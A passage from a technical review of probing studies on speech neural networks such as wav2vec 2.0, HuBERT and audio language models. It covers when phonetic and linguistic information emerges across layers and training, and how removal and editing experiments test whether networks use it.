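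The experiment is strong evidence against the loss as the cause, at least in the smaller versions of these networks. It is less clear which part of the second round matters, because the number of clusters rose from 100 to 500 when their source changed. HuBERT also restarts from random weights and has fixed targets, whereas the targets of wav2vec 2.0 keep changing as it learns. Huo and Dunbar raise both the restart and the fixed targets as possible explanations. Training a first-round network on 500 MFCC clusters would test whether the number of clusters matters.

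### When the units appear

De Heer Kloots and colleagues also followed all nine levels through training, testing a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. To compare their timing, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the best layer's scores:

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))) + c

where x is the number of updates, b is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. They scaled each curve to its own range and marked where the score reached 95 per cent of its maximum. This shows when each level nears its own limit, but not how well the network encodes one level compared with another.

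In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, scores for acoustics rose first, climbing steeply over the first 10,000 updates. Phones, syllables and words followed as a group, and parts of speech and sentence structure came last. In wav2vec 2.0, most linguistic scores began to exceed those of the non-speech baseline around update 10,000, but parts of speech took until about 25,000 updates to do so and sentence structure until about 50,000. In second-round HuBERT, the levels developed more nearly in parallel, and phones and syllables, which its targets represent best, were among the first to plateau.

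The order was generally the same in both copies of each network, so it doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. Training wav2vec 2.0 and one copy of second-round HuBERT further, to 200,000 updates, brought little improvement except in sentence structure. The other copy of HuBERT became unstable after 100,000 updates and was left out.

Tanibata and colleagues started much earlier in training, with a checkpoint after 100 updates, and used classifiers instead of clustering scores. They trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English audiobooks. HuBERT's first round lasted 250,000 updates and its second 400,000. They plotted both rounds on a single axis running to 650,000.

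The best layer's F1 for phone boundaries rose only from 0.65–0.68 after 100 updates to 0.76–0.79 at the end of training. Final scores differed little between layers, ranging from 0.73 to 0.79. The main change was that the top three layers caught up with the others, rising from about 0.65 to 0.75.

Macro-F1 for phoneme identity rose much more, from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Most of the gain came early. In HuBERT, scores for every broad class of phonemes rose from between 0.13 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 0.6 by 10,000 updates. Second-round HuBERT improved most on affricates, such as the "ch" of "church", which rose from 0.60 to 0.78, while plosives such as /p/ gained only 0.02. Tanibata and colleagues suggest that affricates depend more on context, which the upper layers supply. However, the affricate score is an average over just the two affricates in English.

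They conclude that properties close to the acoustic surface appear early in training and abstract ones late. Pitch supports this, since a probe on the lowest layers already explained 82 per cent of the variation in pitch, measured in hertz, after 10,000 updates. The boundary results are weaker evidence. The early scores are no better than the F1 of about 0.70 that evenly spaced guesses reach on TIMIT under similar scoring rules, so they do not show that the network already encoded the boundaries.

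Tasks that start with high scores also have less room to improve. Boundary F1 rose by a quarter to two fifths of the gap between its starting score and 1, while phoneme F1 rose by 71 per cent of its gap in HuBERT and 79 per cent in wav2vec 2.0, so phonemes improved more even relative to the room available. But 1 may not be a realistic limit for a boundary probe that sees one frame at a time. If its limit is close to 0.8, the flat boundary curve reflects the probe more than the network.

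The experiment does not show that wav2vec 2.0 learns phonemes faster or better than HuBERT, because the two models processed different amounts of audio. Each wav2vec 2.0 update used 17.5 minutes of speech (16.8 million samples at 16,000 per second), compared with 4.6 minutes (4.4 million samples) for HuBERT. By the end of training, wav2vec 2.0 had processed about six times as much audio as second-round HuBERT.

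### Whether the peaks move

De Heer Kloots and colleagues report that layer peaks emerge between 10,000 and 50,000 updates and then stay roughly where they are. Tanibata and colleagues report that HuBERT's best layer for phonemes was layer 5 at the end of the first round of training and layer 9 in the second. These findings are compatible because second-round HuBERT is a separate network that starts again from random weights.

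The Dutch results show the same contrast between the two rounds. Results from Tanibata and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0, which trained without interruption, are also consistent with them. From about 20,000 updates onward, the model's best layer for phonemes was layer 7 or 8.

Peaks can still move early in training. Tanibata and colleagues found that layer 1 was best for phonemes at the earliest checkpoints in every network for which they report this. They tested second-round HuBERT only after 250,000 and 400,000 updates in that round, so they cannot tell when its peak reached layer 9.

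The figure for layer 5 is also fragile, because the best layer led by less than 0.002 at the end of the first round and each network was trained only once. Averages over groups of layers are more reliable.

| Layers | First-round HuBERT, 250,000 updates | Second-round HuBERT, 400,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The lowest layers hardly differ, but the upper ones are much better in the second-round network. The linear probe showed the same shift, so the result does not depend on a powerful probe. The networks in the two columns differ in length of training as well as targets. But the second-round peak was already in layer 9 after 250,000 updates, the same number as in the first round, which suggests that the targets caused the shift. Huo and Dunbar's experiment led to the same conclusion.

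### The arrangement of vowels

A phoneme classifier shows only whether sounds are separable. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) tested whether vowels that speakers produce in similar ways also lie close together. They counted the articulatory features that differ between two vowels, from 0 to 12, and looked for a linear map B that minimises

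Σ | ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² − dᵢⱼ |

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states for two vowels and dᵢⱼ is the number of differing features. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances on held-out synthetic speech.

The correlation reached 0.75 in a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English, compared with 0.2 in an untrained one. It was highest between 50 and 80 per cent of the network's depth. It rose gradually over about 90,000 training updates. By then the network had processed around a billion spoken words, including repetitions, which is about a hundred times as many as a child hears in the first year.

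Networks trained on French, music or environmental sounds generally scored much lower than those trained on English. The two larger French networks beat a very small English one, so size mattered too. Since a network trained on non-speech sounds can separate some pairs of consonants almost perfectly, the arrangement of vowels seems to be a more demanding test of what speech training adds.

Orhan and colleagues also found that a rising curve can be misleading. Scores for word meaning rose early in wav2vec 2.0 and then levelled off at a correlation of only about 0.1. Networks trained on music and environmental sounds scored in the same range, so most of this growth probably came from better acoustic representations. Acoustic representations can raise these scores because expressions with similar meanings sometimes also sound alike, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", which share a word.

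### Recognisers and audio language models

Training a network to transcribe speech rewards keeping linguistic information in its last layers. De Heer Kloots and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which phone and word information dropped in the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0 but remained high there after the network was fine-tuned for transcription.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, extended the comparison to 16 speech encoders, including self-supervised networks, recognisers, an audio codec, and the encoders of the audio language models Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. They synthesised 116,300 pairs of sentences that differ in one word or ending, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". A linear probe classified each sentence as acceptable or unacceptable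 from its average hidden state.

In these tests of grammar and meaning, scores for the self-supervised networks, including HuBERT, peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. Scores for the recognisers and audio language models levelled off or kept rising. HuBERT's drop does not contradict the finding that second-round HuBERT keeps phonemes in its last layers, because scores for one linguistic level can fall there while scores for another do not. In the Dutch HuBERT, for example, grammar declined in the top layers but phones did not.

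The recognisers' curves look different after a correction for untrained networks. He and colleagues multiplied the trained network's accuracy a by a factor that depends on the untrained network's accuracy u:

a × (1 + (0.5 − u)/0.5) = 2a(1 − u)

If a is 0.90 and u is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.72. With this correction, scores also fell in the last layers of some recognisers, but continued to rise in Whisper and the Qwen encoders. Accuracy increased slightly with depth in some untrained recognisers, so architecture may explain part of the trained versions' high scores in the top layers. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from Whisper's weights, so its similarity to Whisper is not independent evidence about the effect of a language model.

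Roll and colleagues compared 24 encoders directly on phonemes, most of them from speech recognisers. Seventeen were Transformers and seven were Conformers, which add a convolution to every layer. On average, phoneme scores peaked 21 per cent of the way through the layers in Conformers and 49 per cent in Transformers. Roll and colleagues conclude that Conformers identify phonemes early because convolutions detect local patterns well.

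The scores are too low to support this conclusion. Peak accuracy was between 6 and 17 per cent for 39 phonemes. In Huo and Dunbar's data, always guessing the most common phoneme gave 12 per cent, and linear probes on the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT reached more than 80 per cent. Such a large gap suggests a problem with the labels or the probes. When accuracy is near chance, the peak could fall at almost any layer. Roll and colleagues put the peak for the large HuBERT at the input to the first layer, where other studies find phonemes much harder to extract than in the middle of the network.

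The comparison also mixes architecture with training. Twelve of the 17 Transformers were versions of Whisper, whose phoneme peaks came, on average, 57 per cent of the way through the network. The average for the other five was 31 per cent, much closer to that of the Conformers. A fair test would train a Transformer and a Conformer on the same data with the same objective.

### Audio codecs

Codecs compress sound into a sequence of codes from which a decoder can reconstruct it. Many use several codebooks in turn, where the first gives a rough description of each frame and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. A curve of probe results across codebooks therefore tracks added detail, rather than successive stages of processing as in a Transformer.

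*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared four codecs. EnCodec and DAC learned only to reconstruct sound. Mimi's first codebook also learned to imitate WavLM, and MiMo also learned to transcribe speech. In all four, as in self-supervised networks, words that sound alike had more similar representations than words with similar meanings.

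Shi and colleagues also used MRI films of people talking to measure how well the codes matched the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. As they added codebooks, the match became weaker in EnCodec and DAC but stronger in Mimi and MiMo. Mimi's first codebook carried much phonetic information, which they attribute to WavLM, but phonetic information also built up across the later codebooks when the first was left out.

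The decline in EnCodec and DAC probably occurs because later codebooks add details of the voice and recording, which increasingly affect distances and weighted correlations. Each measurement used the sum of all codebooks up to that point, and this sum describes the sound more accurately as codebooks are added, so the decline does not mean that later codebooks erase phonetic information. A trained phone probe might still improve with every codebook.

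He and colleagues found that their probe of EnCodec scored at chance on grammar tests. They describe the probe's input as the codec's discrete codes. If these were the code numbers themselves, we could learn little about the codec from the result, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and their average over a sentence has no clear meaning. Repeating the test with the vectors that the codes stand for would show whether the choice of input explains the result.

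## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

A layer curve shows where in a network a unit is easiest to extract. It does not show how much of the hidden state reflects that unit or whether later layers use it, and each of these questions needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Phones are decodable from a layer | Train a probe to predict phones from the hidden states |
| Phones account for much of the hidden state | Predict the hidden states from phones and other labels |
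| The network's output depends on phones | Remove or change the phone information, then run the rest of the network |

The second and third claims can both be false when the first is true. Suppose one direction in a layer separates voiced from voiceless sounds perfectly but accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. A probe for voicing will score 100 per cent whether or not the layers above use that direction.

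### Information the task does not need

Belinkov warns in a survey of probing that probes establish correlation rather than causation. A researcher trains the probe, a separate model, on hidden states copied from a frozen network, so randomizing the weights in the layers above the probed one would not change the probe's score.

Networks keep some information that their training task does not require. In the visually grounded network that Alishahi and colleagues probed, a classifier could identify which of two synonyms a caption contained, although both fit the same picture. Shen and colleagues found something similar in the top layers of two fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0. A probe on the version trained to transcribe speech, which does not require identifying the speaker, still identified speakers more often than the baseline did. A probe could also decode phones from the version trained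 to identify speakers. Both versions started from a network that already encoded speakers and phones, so this information may be left over from the earlier training.

### Predicting hidden states from labels

Decoding scores also cannot show which of two properties shapes a layer more. In the original wav2vec 2.0, Shen and colleagues decoded speakers from the twelfth layer with a class-averaged accuracy of 94.5 per cent, and phones from the ninth with 70.3 per cent. Like peak scores for words and phonemes, these figures cannot be compared directly. Which score is higher also depends on the layer, since the speaker score in the ninth layer was only 63.6 per cent.

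Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of the probe. Their *encoding probe* is a linear regression that predicts a frame's hidden state from five sets of features:

- acoustics: 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch, loudness and formants
- phonetics: the estimated probability of each phone at that moment
- speaker: a 1 for the person speaking and a 0 for everyone else
- syntax: the word's part of speech, grammatical role and place in the sentence
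- lexicon: a vector of 100 numbers for the word, learned from text

The score is the *unexplained variance*,

UV = Σ |h − ĥ|² / Σ |h − h̄|²

where h is the true hidden state, ĥ is the prediction and h̄ is the average hidden state. Shen and colleagues then left out one set of features, fitted the regression again and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. Suppose that it is 0.50 with all the features, 0.56 without phonetics and 0.51 without the speaker. Phonetics then contributes 0.06 and the speaker 0.01, and we can compare the two because both are shares of the same variance.

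In both the original network and the version trained for transcription, leaving out acoustics or phonetics raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker. Training for transcription reduced the speaker's contribution further. In the upper layers, it also increased the contribution of phonetics and reduced that of acoustics.

In the version trained to identify speakers, by contrast, leaving out acoustics or phonetics barely changed the unexplained variance from about the seventh layer up, while leaving out the speaker brought it close to 1. Phones could still be decoded from these layers, but they accounted for a negligible part of the hidden states.

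The encoding probe can also help separate properties that usually occur together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. Shen and colleagues found that adding syntactic features improved the prediction even when the regression already included lexical features, although the lexical features contributed more. They conclude that the networks encode some syntax beyond what word identity explains. But their syntactic features include the word's position and the number of words in the utterance, so some of the improvement may come from timing rather than grammar.

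If two sets of features overlap, leaving out either one has little effect, because the other can partly replace it. Shen and colleagues therefore also left out pairs of sets together. The measured contribution also depends on the size of the set. When they compressed the lexicon from 100 numbers to 25, it kept only about 57 per cent of its contribution, and with 10 numbers it kept 29 per cent. They advise caution in ranking different features and put more trust in comparisons of one feature across networks. The speaker's low ranking is probably not due to size, since the speaker set had far more columns than the 25 for acoustics.

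They also point out that a linear regression may miss non-linear relations, that the results depend on the features they chose, and that audiobooks may not represent spontaneous speech. The main limitation is that the method is still observational. A property can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output, or account for very little and still be essential to it.

### Removing a unit

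To test whether a network depends on a property, a researcher can remove it and run the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues introduced a version of this test for text models in 2021 under the name *amnesic probing*. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out its four steps. Applied to phones in a speech recogniser, they would be:

1. Train a probe to check that phones are decodable from the chosen layer.
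2. Remove the phone information from the hidden states, pass them to the next layer and measure how many more words the recogniser gets wrong.
3. Repeat the test with the same amount of random information removed. The first result is evidence about phones only if it is clearly worse than this one.
4. Give the network the phone labels explicitly. If its performance recovers, the loss came from the missing phones rather than from other damage.

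Removing a single direction v of length 1 is simple:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), then h′ is (0, 2). A set of 39 phones needs many directions, which can be chosen using, for example, the weights of a trained probe or *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). LEACE rescales the hidden states so that all directions are uncorrelated and vary equally, removes the directions that vary with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. No linear probe can then do better on the data used to fit LEACE than always giving the most common label.

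A probe's weights are a poor guide to what to remove from a layer, because the layer can hold the same information more than once. Suppose two dimensions both encode voicing, and the probe uses the first while the next layer uses the second. Removing the first has no effect on the output, although the network depends on voicing.

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measured how serious this problem is in the eleventh layer of HuBERT. They used one set of recordings to find the phone directions and other recordings to train and test new probes. The new probes could recover nearly all the phone information from the directions found by logistic regression, but also from the rest of the hidden state after those directions were removed. LEACE did best overall, but its guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and it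 left a substantial amount of phone information in new recordings.

Attention may also let the network recover the removed information. Choi and colleagues found that each frame encodes the previous and next phones in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the current phone. If a researcher removes only the current-phone directions from every frame, the neighbouring frames still hold much of the missing information, and the next attention layer could restore it. A thorough test would also have to remove the directions for the neighbouring phones.

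### Removing text from audio language models

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) uses removal tests to examine whether two language models that accept audio, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, in effect transcribe speech internally and then reason about the text. Billa applied LEACE at nine layers at once so that the models could not recover the information from an unchanged layer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two tasks with synthetic speech: sorting news into four topics and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

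| Information removed | Dimensions | Ultravox, topic | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, topic | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| First word of the utterance | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character at each frame | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 35.5 |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
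| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text representations. The contrast with random directions supports this, but the removal may also have damaged the models' ability to write answers, because Billa applied it while they were writing as well as while they were processing the audio. A model that had lost only the words could still judge about half of the sentences correctly by guessing, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the models no longer produced usable answers. Restricting the removal to the positions that hold audio would separate the loss of the words from damage to writing.

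The random control may also be too weak. The hidden states have about 4,096 dimensions, so 159 random directions account on average for about 4 per cent of their variation. The directions that LEACE removed may account for much more. A stricter control would match the share of variation removed as well as the number of directions.

These tests concern letters and words, but a test of phones in a recogniser would look similar. For retrieval, the nearest equivalent is Harwath and Glass's test, which kept only the frames at activation peaks and so removed whole frames rather than phonetic directions.

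### Damage to other information

Removal can remove too little information or too much. Huo and Dunbar discuss both errors for residualisation. Removing too much mattered less in their study, because they wanted to show that word information survives the loss of phonemes. Removing too much is the more serious error when testing whether a network needs phonemes, because destroying other information will make the output worse whether or not the network uses phonemes.

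Billa could decode pitch and energy up to the last layer of Ultravox, where linear probes explained 83 per cent of the variation in energy and 31 per cent of that in pitch. Removing these properties lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on recognising emotions and 4.0 points on detecting sarcasm, two tasks where tone of voice should matter. Billa concludes that the information is available but largely unused.

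Other results make this conclusion less certain. Removing the same two dimensions lowered Ultravox's scores by 13 to 20 points on three tasks that depend only on the words. Billa suggests that the pitch and energy probes may have picked up artefacts of the synthetic speech in those tasks. Ultravox also scored only 57.2 per cent on sarcasm, a two-way choice, before the removal, so its score had little room to fall. Removing random directions lowered its emotion score from 40.8 to 18.9 per cent, far more than removing pitch and energy did. Billa accepts that the emotion results need caution because any disturbance seems to lower the score.

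After Billa removed pitch and energy information in Qwen2-Audio, the share of characters that a probe could recover fell by up to 0.25. A drop in the model's accuracy could therefore come from losing text information rather than pitch.

Naowarat and colleagues propose routinely measuring such side effects by probing for a second property after removing the first. In HuBERT, the best methods removed phone directions with little harm to speaker information, and speaker directions with little harm to phone information. Removing speaker information completely was harder. Directions fitted to 40 speakers did not capture new voices well. Using more dimensions captured the new voices better but also removed more phone information. They conclude that no linear method can remove all the speaker information without affecting phone recognition.

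Another way to remove a sound is to use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. *AudioSAE* (2026) deleted features starting with those that best distinguished the spoken letter "A". Deleting the first 1,152, about 19 per cent of the features, made "A" almost impossible to classify. The other vowels could still be classified until more than 27 per cent were deleted. This is some evidence that different sounds have separate features, but the margin is modest. The paper also reports that erasing a speech sound requires deleting hundreds or thousands of features, compared with tens for a concept such as gender in a text model.

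### Reading a layer with the network's own decoder

Some tests avoid the problem of choosing a probe by using parts of the network itself. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes a method called Encoder Lens for speech recognisers with an encoder and a decoder. It skips the later encoder layers and passes an earlier layer's hidden states to the decoder, which produces a transcript. A good transcript shows that the decoder can use the information in that layer, but a bad one is less informative because the decoder was trained only on the last layer's output.

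In a similar test of Ultravox, Billa used the model's own output weights to turn the last hidden state at each audio position into a word. Only 34 per cent of these words were in the true transcript. Billa then gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama, the language model inside Ultravox. The copy identified news topics correctly 88.1 per cent of the time, and its answers nearly always matched Ultravox's. On sentiment, it scored 51.3 per cent, compared with 84.2 per cent for Ultravox.

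The rough text is therefore enough to identify a topic, since a word like "football" may be sufficient. It is not enough to judge sentiment, which can depend on a single "not". Agreement on topics does not prove that Ultravox relies on this text, because any system that recognizes the same few words would give the same answers.

### Editing a unit

Instead of removing a phone, a researcher can change it into another one. This is a more specific test, because it predicts what the new output should be as well as that the output will change. Random damage could make a recogniser mishear "town", but it would rarely make it hear "down". The steps are:

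1. Choose an input and a change, such as [t] to [d].
2. Compute the difference between the average hidden states for the two sounds.
3. Add this difference to the hidden states of the chosen sound.
4. Run the rest of the frozen network and check whether the output changes as predicted, and only there.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, edited a small recurrent network that repeats English words. The network receives phoneme symbols instead of audio. Its encoder compresses a word into one vector z, from which its decoder produces the phonemes again. To turn "ant" into "ast", they changed the vector to

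z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

where x_old and x_new are vectors for /n/ and /s/, p is the position in the word, φ(p) is a learned set of scaling factors for that position, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element. The edit counted as a success only if the decoder produced the whole new sequence correctly.

They compared several hypotheses about how the network stores position. In one, the direction of a phoneme's vector gives its identity and the length gives its position. In another, the direction also rotates steadily from one position to the next. Edits based on rotation worked best, and a control showed that the advantage did not come from extra parameters. Edits failed more often when the new word would break the sound patterns of English.

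This is strong evidence that the decoder uses the edited information, although Momeni and colleagues trained φ to produce the desired output. This network has to use phonemes, however, because they are its input and output. The experiment shows how to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, but not whether networks trained on audio also depend on phonemes.

Choi and colleagues edited a network that does process audio. They computed directions for eight phonetic features, much as in their study of neighbouring phones, and added a multiple of one direction v to the frames of one phone in the last layer of WavLM:

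h′ₜ = hₜ + λv

A vocoder, a separate network trained to turn WavLM's hidden states back into sound, produced the edited recordings. For each feature, the researchers edited 3,000 utterances with values of λ between −5 and 5 and measured the resulting sound.

All eight features changed the sound in the direction phonetics predicts, and the changes were gradual. A larger λ for the voicing vector made voicing start earlier in [b]. The nasal vector weakened the burst of [b] and added a low murmur. The rounding vector lowered the formants of [i], as rounding the lips would, even though English has no such rounded vowel. Some effects levelled off, since a sound that is already voiced cannot become much more voiced.

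These results show that the directions carry detailed phonetic information, but they don't show that WavLM uses them. Choi and colleagues made the edits after WavLM's last layer, so only the vocoder processed them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effects may come from the vocoder rather than from WavLM. To test whether a network uses such directions, a researcher could make the same edit in a middle layer of a speech recogniser and check whether "town" becomes "down" in the transcript.

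The best layer for such an edit may not be the best layer for a probe. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) reports that speaking rate could be decoded across much of a speech synthesiser, but that editing it in the hidden states changed the speech only when the edit was made in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, the researchers edited layer 14, which they chose by trying edits at several depths, not by comparing probe scores. A failed edit in another layer does not prove that the network does not use the information there, because later layers may overwrite an early edit, and too few layers may remain to act on a late one.

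### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Pimentel and colleagues showed that every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the hidden states. A probe that scores at chance gives a bound of about zero, which is compatible with any amount of information.

A method may underestimate what a layer encodes if it doesn't suit the way the layer stores the information. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* compares two ways of finding word boundaries in HuBERT. On LibriSpeech, the best published method based on peaks had an F1 of 43.9, while the study's detector, RoSeg, reached 64.3. RoSeg projects the frames onto a plane in which the average word traces a circle, and marks a boundary each time a circle is complete.

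RoSeg relied more on labels, because it needs known word boundaries to find the plane. But labels alone were not enough, since RoSeg did not work well on an untrained HuBERT. The untrained network's hidden states also traced a rough circle when averaged over many words, so a pattern in the averages may not exist in individual words.

Too little data, like the wrong method, can make a probe miss information that a layer contains. Naowarat and colleagues' speaker directions failed on new voices, but they captured the speaker information almost perfectly when fitted and tested on the same 40 speakers. The failure therefore does not show that the layer lacks speaker information.

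Poor labels are a third explanation, and may have contributed to Muthu and colleagues' low scores for phone boundaries in dysarthric speech.

A failed probe can also undermine a removal test. In Ultravox's first layer, Billa's probe recovered 3 per cent of the characters, compared with 50 per cent in Qwen2-Audio. Trying to remove the character information hurt Ultravox's performance less than Qwen2-Audio's on most tasks. Billa points out that the procedure cannot erase what the probe cannot read, so the smaller drop does not show that Ultravox depends less on characters.

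A null result is more convincing if the same probe, with the same labels and amount of data, succeeds on another layer or network. It is also more convincing if the score has stopped improving with more training data and a non-linear probe does no better. These checks support a limited conclusion, for example that phones are harder to decode from one layer than from another.

### When decodability is enough

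For some purposes, such as protecting privacy, it does not matter whether the network uses the information, as Shen and colleagues note. If a company stores or shares hidden states instead of recordings, anyone who obtains them can train a probe to identify the speakers. Given a single frame from the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, a linear probe identified the right speaker 95 per cent of the time, among speakers it had been trained on. If a probe fails to identify speakers, that is little reassurance, because an attacker may have a better one.

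Probe results can also help in choosing which layer to feed into another system. Huo and Dunbar used hidden states from HuBERT's ninth layer for word discovery because an earlier study had found that layer most closely aligned with words. The new system replaces HuBERT's remaining layers, so the choice depends on whether that system can extract the information. A probe is a good guide if it resembles the new system. If the system is much more powerful than the probe, a different layer may be best, as happened when fine-tuning recovered more word information from the later layers of XLS-R than a linear probe could.
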